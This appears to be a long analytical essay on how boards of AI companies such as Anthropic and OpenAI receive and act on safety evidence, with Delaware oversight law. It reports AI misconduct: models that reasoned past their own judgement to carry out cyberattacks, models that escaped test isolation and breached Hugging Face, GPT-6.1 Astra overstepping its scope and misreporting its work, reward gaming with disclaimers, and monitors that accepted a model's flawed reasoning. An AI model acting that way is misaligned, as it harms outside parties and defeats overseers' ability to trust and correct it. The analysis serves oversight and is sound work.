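Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) Anthropic added that the boundary between the two kinds of failure is not perfectly sharp, and it included evidence that pointed toward an alignment failure. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had written early in its reasoning that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real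 internet, then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had described the incidents as more of an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is accurate but leaves out Anthropic's remark about the boundary.

In mid-August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents, though according to The Next Web it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". In June, Anthropic had corrected a system card whose summary mistakenly said "low" where the full text said "very low". A director who saw only the word "low" could not have known whether it was an error or a deliberate change in the rating.

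Congress received the firmest version. According to thezvi, AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic included a letter it later walked back, in which it told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The letter was probably Anthropic's 24 August reply to Greg Casar, a member of Congress who had asked about the incidents. If so, Anthropic sent it ten days after publishing the higher risk rating.

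A week after that reply, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a different explanation. It cited a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues", which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and withdrew part of the July account. It regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Staff had since rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the record with altered evidence. Stronger evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did until that evidence was unambiguous. Staff had also shown the same computer output, without the earlier context, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system.

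The reruns also weakened one of Anthropic's reasons for "cautious optimism" in July, which was that its newest model had stopped by itself once it worked out that its target was real. In the reruns, that model usually carried on with the attack, so its earlier good behaviour may have been luck. Anthropic had warned in July against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents, but that warning is much harder to repeat than "the newest model stopped".

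The sentence to Congress is still defensible if read narrowly, because Anthropic found no sign in September that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. The fault lay in how the models reasoned and what they were willing to do. But a member of Congress would need to know the field well to notice that denying "misaligned goals" does not rule out those faults. The people who wrote the letter may have worked from July's main conclusion, as uncertainty absorption would predict, or they may have wanted to reassure Congress, and the wording is consistent with both explanations. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in his reply to Calvin that the matter could have been handled better.

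Casar had noticed a problem before the September assessment came out. Anthropic's reply had told him that Mythos 5 correctly identified its plan as an attack if the environment was real, then convinced itself that the environment wasn't real. In his answer of 2 September, Casar (2026) objected that a model which "reasons its way past its own correct conclusion" was exactly what he had asked the company to rule out. He could object without technical training because Anthropic had sent him some of the evidence along with its conclusion.

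### When AI systems do the summarising

Casar had also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents. Its staff found a fourth while gathering records for METR, which is investigating all four. In July the company had said that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs, which many readers would have taken to mean a fairly complete check. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on an AI-run search, which missed a set of transcripts.

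Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 9.2 million would need nearly 400 working years, so the company could not realistically have done this without AI. But an AI system now interprets the safety evidence before it reaches the evaluators, who used to be the first to interpret it.

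An AI intermediary can also accept a mistaken conclusion from the model it is checking. Anthropic tested whether its new monitoring systems would have caught the original incidents, and found that the monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. They accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. As with the manager who wrote "about 5%", a false reassurance can be passed on without any intent to mislead.

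Warnings can also get lost when they pass from an AI system to people. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

A similar chain supports one of the conclusions in the August risk report. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not run on about 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models. The company had Claude Sonnet 5 check what the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading flagged transcripts shows how often the model raised a false alarm, but not how much misuse it missed. A director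 who hears "we checked every conversation and found no clear misuse" would need to know that a model did the checking and that staff read only 92 transcripts.

In its safety framework, Anthropic says that AI systems may one day do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and be good at deceiving people. It recommends that all developers then meet very high standards of evidence and consider whether "much of the key evidence is suspect due to the possibility of manipulation" by AI, but says it can't commit to doing this alone. The recommendation applies only once AI could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or has dramatically sped up progress. Anthropic says it hasn't reached that point.

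However, AI systems were already doing some of this analysis by the summer of 2026. The recommendation is about deliberate manipulation, but Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in the test incidents, and the monitor still made its mistake. So there is a case for asking, well before AI could replace the research staff, how much of the evidence an AI system has filtered.

The August risk report includes Claude's review of a draft of the report. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, it opened with a statement that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models, then described the draft as candid and largely faithful.

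It also criticized one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. It objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about alignment when it could have published an abstracted version. It disclosed that senior people had argued both for and against raising the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not expand the report to address them.

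In this case, an AI intermediary restored doubts that the human authors had cut. No director could search a company's internal messages in 24 minutes, and an employee might hesitate to write that her senior colleagues disagreed.

But the reviewer was a copy of the model whose biased reasoning worried Anthropic most in the test incidents. In its September assessment, the company reported that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. The risk report was for publication, so the reviewer may have been less candid, though that finding came from questions about the model's own conduct and may not apply to reviewing a document. Still, the board can rely on the criticisms more safely than the praise, because staff can check whether a mechanism failed repeatedly but would have to redo the whole review to check the "largely faithful" verdict.

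### Which doubts have to survive

Directors still don't need to read the transcripts, because an executive with too much to read loses control of decisions as surely as one with too little information. March and Simon also saw a use for official figures, because departments can't coordinate their plans if each works from its own estimate. A company has to shorten its safety evidence, so the important choice is which doubts to keep in the summary.

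Managers should tell the board about a doubt if settling it could change the board's decision. Suppose a board will release a model only if the risk of some harm is below 10%. If the estimate is 5% and the plausible range is 1% to 8%, the range can stay in an appendix. If the range is 1% to 20%, the board needs to see it, because the true figure could be above or below the limit. If a manager writes "about 5%" in both cases, the board can't tell whether the risk might exceed its limit.

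Each of the most important doubts in these cases could have been stated in one sentence, so lack of space doesn't explain why they were left out. Moore and Aldrich needed to hear that Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F and had not changed their minds. Columbia's managers needed to know that nobody had tested Crater on debris anywhere near the size of the piece that hit the shuttle. Congress needed to know that Anthropic was inferring what its models believed from what they had written.

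It is much easier to identify the warning that mattered after an accident. Columbia accident investigators counted more than 3,000 waivers for shuttle parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle and its crew. No manager could have given each of them proper attention before every launch. A practical rule would be to give priority to whatever has changed since the last approval. On the night before Challenger's launch, the cold was one of the few known problems that were new.

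Asking staff for more caveats could make the one that matters hard to find. While training an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the model learned to earn it by adding excessive disclaimers. Staff whose managers praise them for caution might do something similar.

Sending the main argument along with the label helps more, because a reader can then accept one and question the other, as METR did in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Keeping the evidence also matters, because nobody can recheck a conclusion from a green mark alone. Anthropic could correct its July account because it still had the transcripts.

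A summary cannot include doubts that nobody had. When Anthropic rated a risk "very low" in its February risk report, it had not thought of its contractors' platforms as a source of danger, so a better summary of the February evidence would not have helped. Anthropic has since revised the rating to "low".

When a doubt is dropped from a summary, the evaluator who first wrote it down is the most likely to notice, so she should see the board's slide before the board does. She also has to be willing to speak up. When a NASA manager asked everyone on the teleconference whether they disagreed with Thiokol's new recommendation, nobody said anything.

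## How the leading AI companies assign these decisions

The two NASA officials who could have stopped the Challenger launch never heard that the engineers objected. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on who may stop a model and who must hear about it. The table below takes Anthropic's rules from version 3.4 of its safety framework, in force since July 2026, and OpenAI's from its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and later statements.

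| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who interprets the safety evidence | Staff experts, who also draft the risk report | Research leads for separate subjects, who report to the head of safety |
| Who recommends | No separate body; the report goes up with colleagues' criticism attached | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | "OpenAI Leadership" |
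| Who can overrule them | The board, which normally hears after the decision; the board and a separate trust must approve first if the case leans on comparisons with rivals | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release |
| What goes to the board | The decision, the risk report, the staff's criticism, and quarterly updates on suspected breaches | Leadership's decisions on safeguards and major releases, which the committee oversees |

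### Two people decide at Anthropic

At Anthropic, colleagues check a draft risk report for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide.

Anthropic's framework doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree, or who appoints the officer and who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can dismiss the officer, the officer has less authority than a joint decision suggests.

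The officer interprets the framework and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. Combining these jobs helps because someone who knows why a rule exists can apply it sensibly. But an officer who reads a vague phrase leniently in one decision could later propose wording that makes that reading official.

Anthropic's board gets a vote in one situation, when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision. This is the argument that a model is acceptable because it adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the directors, must then both approve the risk report.

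Suppose staff think a model has a 2% chance of contributing to some catastrophe, but that nine-tenths of this risk would exist anyway because people could use a rival's model. Releasing it would then add only 0.2 percentage points. Two people can approve the release if the report's argument is that 2% is acceptable, but the directors and trustees must also agree if the argument is that 2% is too high and the added 0.2 points are acceptable. The model and the numbers are the same in both cases, so whoever drafts the argument influences who decides.

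Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the comparison with rivals played a "major role". Still, an executive who wanted to avoid a vote would have some trouble hiding that role. The company promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, and employees who see the full report could notice if the reasoning depended on the comparison.

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, rather than with each release. Each report covers the company up to a date no more than 30 days before publication, so its information may be seven months old by the time the next one appears. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The framework does not require anyone to send these analyses to the board, although directors can read the public version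 and ask questions.

### The board's say over the rules

Anthropic's board has more say over the company's framework than over individual models. The board must approve every change, in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

One of the July changes was hard for an outsider to assess. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, defined partly by whether the rate of progress has doubled. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI's help, but AI keeps it at the old rate. AI has then doubled progress compared with what would have happened, but progress is no faster than before. Under the July wording, this does not cross the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the trend would probably continue rather than speed up, and the threshold is meant for runaway progress.

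That seems a fair reading. But a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must then get an outside review if it also heavily redacts the public risk report. By approving the change, directors helped decide when such a review is required. A director with no research background would have needed the staff to point this out.

Anthropic has also decided against having its board approve tests in advance. In October 2024 it explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for this. The board could still receive the list of planned tests without approving it, and so notice if a result was missing.

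The July version also reduced the number of employees who must see the full risk report. Previously, all staff with regular clearance received it. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, under 4% of the workforce, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons. The smaller group may well include everyone who could spot a mistake, but the framework doesn't commit Anthropic to any method of choosing its members.

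### Who can overrule Anthropic's chief executive

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, for people with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust can remove the directors it elects, but it can't directly dismiss the CEO, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The trustees would have to find directors willing to do so.

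Since April 2026, the framework has required Anthropic to brief the trustees regularly on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. The trustees can also demand an outside review of a risk report. They can use that power without knowing how to interpret test results, which some of them probably can't do. Anthropic announced the appointment to the Trust of Ben Bernanke, an economist who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. He knows a great deal about institutions under stress but presumably less about how to judge whether an evaluator has drawn out a model's full ability. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

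Anthropic's seven founders together control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. They decide by majority how to vote the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so any four of them can decide the vote. Amodei, the chief executive, has one of the seven votes, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, has another. She also chairs the board, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes, so one of Amodei's own senior executives leads the body that oversees him.

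Thezvi reads Anthropic's share prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees vote on such special matters through a separate class of shares, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. This would give Anthropic's staff a legal way to resist the Trust, whereas OpenAI's staff could oppose the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 only by threatening to leave. That power could protect the company from trustees who make a bad mistake, but the Trust might also lose a dispute in which most of the company backed the chief executive.

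Anthropic's prospectus also describes a safety and risk committee of the board. Its members include Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom the Trust appointed as a director. He is a physician and has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic, so he has seen companies prove a product's safety to regulators who could reject it. But the safety framework doesn't mention the committee and assigns the board's duties to the board as a whole, so it is unclear from the framework whether the committee sees risk reports before the full board does or can delay a decision.

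### OpenAI separates advice from decisions

OpenAI's staff prepare one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. OpenAI explained in April 2025 that its Safety Advisory Group reviews both, judges how much risk remains and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to release. Leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved any safety concerns (OpenAI, 2025).

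To override this advice, OpenAI's leaders have to reject a recommendation, which somebody can record. At Anthropic, the officer takes part in the decision, so a disagreement with the chief executive could end in a compromise that leaves no record. OpenAI's process is easier to check in this respect. However, OpenAI's advisers are company leaders from different departments, and some of them may want the launch as much as the people they advise.

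In May 2026 OpenAI announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). It overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework*, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently. A director who hears that a model poses no catastrophic risk would have to ask which definition the staff used. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

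OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages. Researchers train and test a model in isolation, then employees use it for practical work, then outside customers get it. The model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group" and overseen by the board's committee.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that the group "reviews both reports". The newer wording could mean that some important decisions now bypass the group. It could also loosely describe a process that now includes many more decisions, since senior people can't discuss every change to a test environment. As OpenAI wrote the sentence, "may" also applies to the committee's oversight. The wording of the rewritten framework will matter more, because a blog post doesn't amend a framework. Meanwhile, a director could ask for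 a list of the decisions that neither the group nor the committee looked at.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, got onto the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee's power to delay a release would not have prevented this, because the harm happened during testing. To prevent similar accidents, someone must be able to stop a training run or a test, and directors need to know who that is.

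### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways of containing them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report and included a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

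Both sides describe senior people in charge of separate subjects, but they disagree about whether these people still form a team. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. For an executive, it matters more whether anyone combines their findings. Constantin wrote that no single team now has the whole picture.

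This could go wrong even if each lead answers correctly for their own subject. Suppose the biology lead puts the risk of serious misuse at 1% if the model's filters work and 20% if somebody gets round them. She assumes they work and reports 1%. The cybersecurity lead has found a 15% chance that attackers could use the model to defeat its own filters, but he leaves it out of his report because it wouldn't threaten anyone's computer network. The overall risk of serious misuse is 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 20%, or 3.85%, nearly four times what the biology lead reported.

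A single team might have caught this because the two leads would have read each other's drafts. With separate owners, Jain or the Safety Advisory Group has to catch it. Jain may be able to, but she has three subjects to follow and depends on leads who may not know which of their findings matter to the others. The group includes people from different departments, so it seems well placed to notice, but only if it reviews the case, which makes the "may" in OpenAI's November post more important.

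Splitting the work has advantages too. A biologist on a biology team probably learns about new methods sooner than one on a general risk team, and each lead can speak directly to the people building the relevant safeguards. A central team can also miss connections, especially if it is small and rushed. Neither OpenAI nor the Financial Times has published enough for outsiders to judge which arrangement produced better assessments.

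OpenAI had already moved its safety staff closer to its researchers. Johannes Heidecke left the company after the release of GPT-5.6, and Jain temporarily took over his job, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. The safety department now reports to Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in decisions about model development and launches. The merger also puts one executive in charge of both making progress and judging its dangers, which conflicts with Holmström and Milgrom's argument for separating jobs.

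Yeniçağ also reported that OpenAI had kept the post of Head of Preparedness. In its August statement, OpenAI named only Jain as the person the subject leads report to. If the Head of Preparedness is meant to see all the risks together, the company has not explained how the leads' findings reach that person.

### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model to the public. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users. These faults aren't specific to cybersecurity, biology or self-improvement, so none of the three subject leads was clearly responsible for raising them.

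OpenAI has not said publicly who made the decision. Jain gave the reasons, and the company's November post attributes "holding back models like GPT‑6.1 Astra" to OpenAI as a whole. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation for leadership to accept or reject. The board's committee could also have used its power to delay. Or the safety staff might have told leadership informally that the model wasn't ready, in which case nobody would have proposed a release to the group.

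If OpenAI's leadership wanted to release the model and the committee stopped it, the board has the power to block a release and is willing to use it. If leadership and the safety staff agreed from the start, the case shows that safety concerns can delay a product, but the board's influence remains unknown.

It is also a fairly easy case, because safety and commercial interests mostly favored the same decision. A model that goes beyond its instructions and then misdescribes its work is dangerous, and many business customers would refuse to use it. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its models had accessed the websites of the US securities regulator and the Census Bureau, so another incident would have been embarrassing. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and only the safety staff wanted to stop.

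Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up a model that Jain said was less "lazy" than earlier ones, in that it kept working on a task when it met an obstacle. The same persistence can lead a model to bypass an obstacle that someone put there on purpose. Staff therefore had to choose how much overstepping to accept for the sake of persistence, and that choice set the "bar". A board that asks only whether a model met the bar leaves staff to decide where the bar should be.

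### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules are detailed compared with those of other AI companies. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave each company a percentage on each criterion, quoted the passages that supported it and explained their reasoning.

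Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median score was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Companies could gain most on governance, which covers who makes decisions, who challenges them, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that combined the best existing practices would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risks don't exist yet.

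One criterion was whether the framework describes a dedicated executive risk officer:

| Company | Score for an executive risk officer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% |
| Microsoft | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | 0% |

The frameworks of Microsoft and two smaller developers, Cohere and G42, mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail. A zero for Google DeepMind or Meta means that its framework identifies no such officer whom an outsider could hold responsible, though someone at the company may still do this work. The twelve companies' frameworks often left unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

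Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, defined here as a unit inside the company that checks its controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. Without one, directors who want to know whether staff ran the promised tests have to ask the staff responsible for them or hire an outside auditor. This is one of the easier gaps to close, because an auditor can compare a list of planned tests with the logs without interpreting the results.

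These scores measure what companies wrote down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ from the documents, that they looked for commitments rather than judging how good they were, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for a risk officer because it described the job clearly, but a director can't tell from that score whether the officer would oppose Amodei over a valuable release.

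California's law on advanced AI may also discourage precise promises. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a breach is legally unclear. A regulator has little to enforce when a company writes "may" instead of "will", so company lawyers might prefer the vaguer word even though a fine of that size is small for these companies.

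### What has changed since the scoring

Anthropic has replaced the framework that scored 34%. The February 2026 version added risk reports and a public list of safety goals, and dropped the promise to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable regardless of what competitors did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI welcomed the extra transparency but observed that the new documents still rely largely on the company's own account. It thought honesty about constraints was better than retaining promises the company wouldn't keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

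Stelling and colleagues had warned that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Anthropic now allows itself to argue from such comparisons, but only with the approval of the board and the Trust. The directors can refuse an argument that other companies are just as dangerous, but they would still rely on Anthropic's staff to estimate how dangerous those companies are.

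In its current framework, Anthropic also commits to regular internal reviews of how staff are implementing it and a roughly annual outside check of whether they followed its main procedures. The framework doesn't specify who carries out the internal reviews or whether the results go to the board. If the results go only to the officer responsible for implementing the framework, the reviews aren't an internal audit in the usual sense.

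OpenAI has added its second framework, safety cases, and reviews at each stage of a model's development. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It could help directors by letting them ask which claim is weakest. Whether it would raise OpenAI's governance score depends on the rewritten *Preparedness Framework*, particularly whether that document names the people who decide.

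### What outsiders still can't see

Neither company publishes in full the papers its directors receive, so outsiders can't check whether the directors saw a range of estimates or only a pass mark. Anthropic comes closer. It publishes a redacted version of the risk report its board gets, but doesn't routinely publish the staff's criticism of the draft or the decision that Amodei and the officer send with the report. OpenAI publishes safety findings with its major models, but not the advisory group's recommendations or what leadership shows the Safety and Security Committee.

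Recorded dissent is mostly private as well. Outsiders learned from an AI system's review of the draft, which Anthropic published, that senior people at the company had argued about the August risk rating. Anthropic could have a good reason to keep the rest of its staff's criticism private, since people may write less frankly if they expect journalists to read it. The company could avoid that problem by publishing the main objections without names.

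Both companies could also disclose how often executives reject their safety staff's advice, but neither has. A count alone would be easy to misread, because leadership that rejected three recommendations might have released three models that staff wanted to delay, or delayed three that staff were ready to release. To make the count useful, the companies would have to report which way each decision went and whether the board knew. OpenAI could start by saying who decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended, without revealing anything sensitive about the model.

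## When directors may legally rely on experts

Outsiders sometimes learn what a board received, because shareholders who sue the directors can obtain minutes and board papers. Two such lawsuits, over contaminated ice cream and the Boeing 737 MAX, show what courts expect directors to know about safety. Shareholders brought both in Delaware, whose law governs the duties of directors at many US companies, wherever they operate. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware companies.

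Delaware law lets directors rely on what experts tell them, but also requires them to try to ensure that news of serious danger reaches the board.

### Whom a director may believe

Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions and reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects good-faith reliance on anyone else, such as an outside evaluator, if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the person was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf.

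Under the wording, those two conditions apply only to outsiders. A director relying on a report from the company's own safety lead needs only to do so in good faith. Competence still matters, since a director who knows that the safety lead lacks it would have trouble claiming good faith. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) calls good faith the most important and trickiest requirement.

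Suppose a director reads a staff report concluding that a new model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. Section 141(e) doesn't require her to be able to check that conclusion, or even to follow the reasoning. She would probably lose the section's protection if she knew that staff had never run the main test.

The section covers directors and members of board committees but doesn't mention officers, so someone who approves a release as chief executive can't rely on its wording. After a Delaware judge discussed the section's limits in a case called Rural Metro, the law firm Skadden (2014) warned that even conscientious directors may not be "fully protected", the phrase the section uses.

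It is also unclear whether directors may rely on reports by AI systems. Claude, for example, reviewed Anthropic's draft risk report, but it is not an officer, an employee or, presumably, a person. A director who relied on that review might have to argue that it was a company record, or that it became an employee's report when an employee presented it to the board.

### The duty to find out

Delaware law also requires directors to make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings them important information. William Allen, then head of the state's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, set out this duty in a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company. Directors breach it if they completely fail to set up such a system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Lawyers often call the second kind of claim a "red flags" claim because it usually alleges that directors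 ignored a warning.

In Delaware, carelessness alone does not make directors liable for a failure of oversight. Courts treat such a failure as disloyalty and therefore require bad faith, which means the directors knew they weren't doing their job. A company's charter can free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but it cannot excuse disloyalty.

In 2015 ice cream from Blue Bell, a Texas company, caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight software that depended on a single sensor pushed their noses down. Shareholders in both companies sued the directors. The table summarises their allegations.

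| | Blue Bell | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for product safety | None | None until April 2019, after both crashes |
| Regular time for safety at board meetings | None | None until after the second crash |
| What managers knew | Ten positive tests for listeria in 2014 | Employees' safety complaints, some of which reached senior managers |
| What the board heard | An outside sanitation audit "went well" | The plane was safe, and a report that Boeing had withheld information was false |
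| What the board didn't ask for | Constant updates once the recalls began | The safety effects of larger engines, when it approved the plane in 2011 |

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal of a shareholder's claim against Blue Bell's directors. The lower court had reasoned that the shareholder was really complaining about how well the company's controls worked. The directors argued that Blue Bell followed food regulations, gave its employees safety manuals and commissioned audits, and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. Chief Justice Strine answered that none of this showed a system for telling the board about food safety. Managers mention operations at almost any board meeting, so if that were enough, he wrote, the Caremark duty would be "a chimera".

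Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, applied the same reasoning to aircraft. Boeing's internal Safety Review Board handled employees' concerns but had no link to the directors. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, sent the directors reports, but he chose when to send them and what to include. He first wrote to them about the October 2018 crash a week after it happened, and their first call about it, on 23 November, was optional. The US aviation regulator had by then estimated that the existing fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing fixed the software. In February the directors decided to delay any investigation of their own, and a second plane crashed less than a month later.

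Even if Boeing's directors believed their chief executive's reports, which section 141(e) appears to allow, that does not excuse them for never arranging to get other reports.

### What the judges did and didn't decide

Neither Strine nor Zurn found that any director had broken the law. The directors had asked them to dismiss the claims before trial. At that stage, a judge assumes the shareholders' specific allegations are true and draws reasonable inferences in their favour. The facts in the table are therefore allegations, though many rest on the companies' own documents.

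The shareholders also had to show why they, rather than Boeing's board, should bring the suit. The company had lost the money, so the claim belonged to the company, and its board would normally decide whether to pursue it. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if they show that most directors couldn't judge the matter fairly, for example because those directors would probably be liable themselves. Zurn found that Boeing's shareholders had shown this for the claim against the directors. She dismissed the claim against the officers because the shareholders hadn't shown that the board was incapable of pursuing it.

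Strine's court sent the Blue Bell case back to the lower court. Boeing's board agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing’s Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*. Neither outcome is a finding of liability, though the size of Boeing's settlement suggests that the defendants took the case seriously.

Leading AI companies would be harder to sue on this ground. Strine observed that shareholders usually lose if the board had a relevant committee, regular reports or outside monitors. He cited a case against General Motors, whose cars had killed customers, which the court dismissed because GM had a system for reporting risks to the board and the shareholders argued only that it should have been better. OpenAI's board has a safety committee, and Anthropic's receives risk reports and quarterly updates. This part of the test depends little on whether directors can interpret what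 they receive, so the duty does much more to address the access gap than the judgement gap.

### Officers owe the duty too

Directors depend on officers for most of what they know. In 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the oversight duty to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, who ran human resources at McDonald's, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. According to LexPlug's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation Case Brief*, an officer must make a good-faith effort to set up information systems for his own area, and must deal with red flags or report them upward. Like a director, an officer is liable only if he acted in bad faith.

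In January, the judge refused Fairhurst's request to dismiss the claim. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the court then dismissed the lawsuit on 1 March because the shareholders had no adequate claim against the directors and so couldn't take the decision to sue away from the board. The court ruled in the case that officers owe the duty, but nobody proved that Fairhurst had breached it.

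The duty could still matter a great deal to a safety lead, who decides which of the staff's doubts reach the board. He may be personally liable if he hides a serious warning to protect a launch date, but almost certainly not if he writes "about 5%" because the form has no room for a range. Delaware leaves officers' titles and duties to a company's bylaws or a board resolution, so the title "Responsible Scaling Officer" may not determine whether someone is legally an officer. The McDonald's ruling doesn't extend the duty to an ordinary evaluator.

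### One page and a dissent

Suppose an AI company's board has a safety committee that meets every quarter. Before a release, the directors receive a one-page summary that rates the model "low risk". Its last line mentions that one evaluator disagreed and that her memo is available on request, but nobody requests it. Three months later, criminals use the model to shut down a chain of hospitals by a method the memo described. The company's shares collapse, and its shareholders sue.

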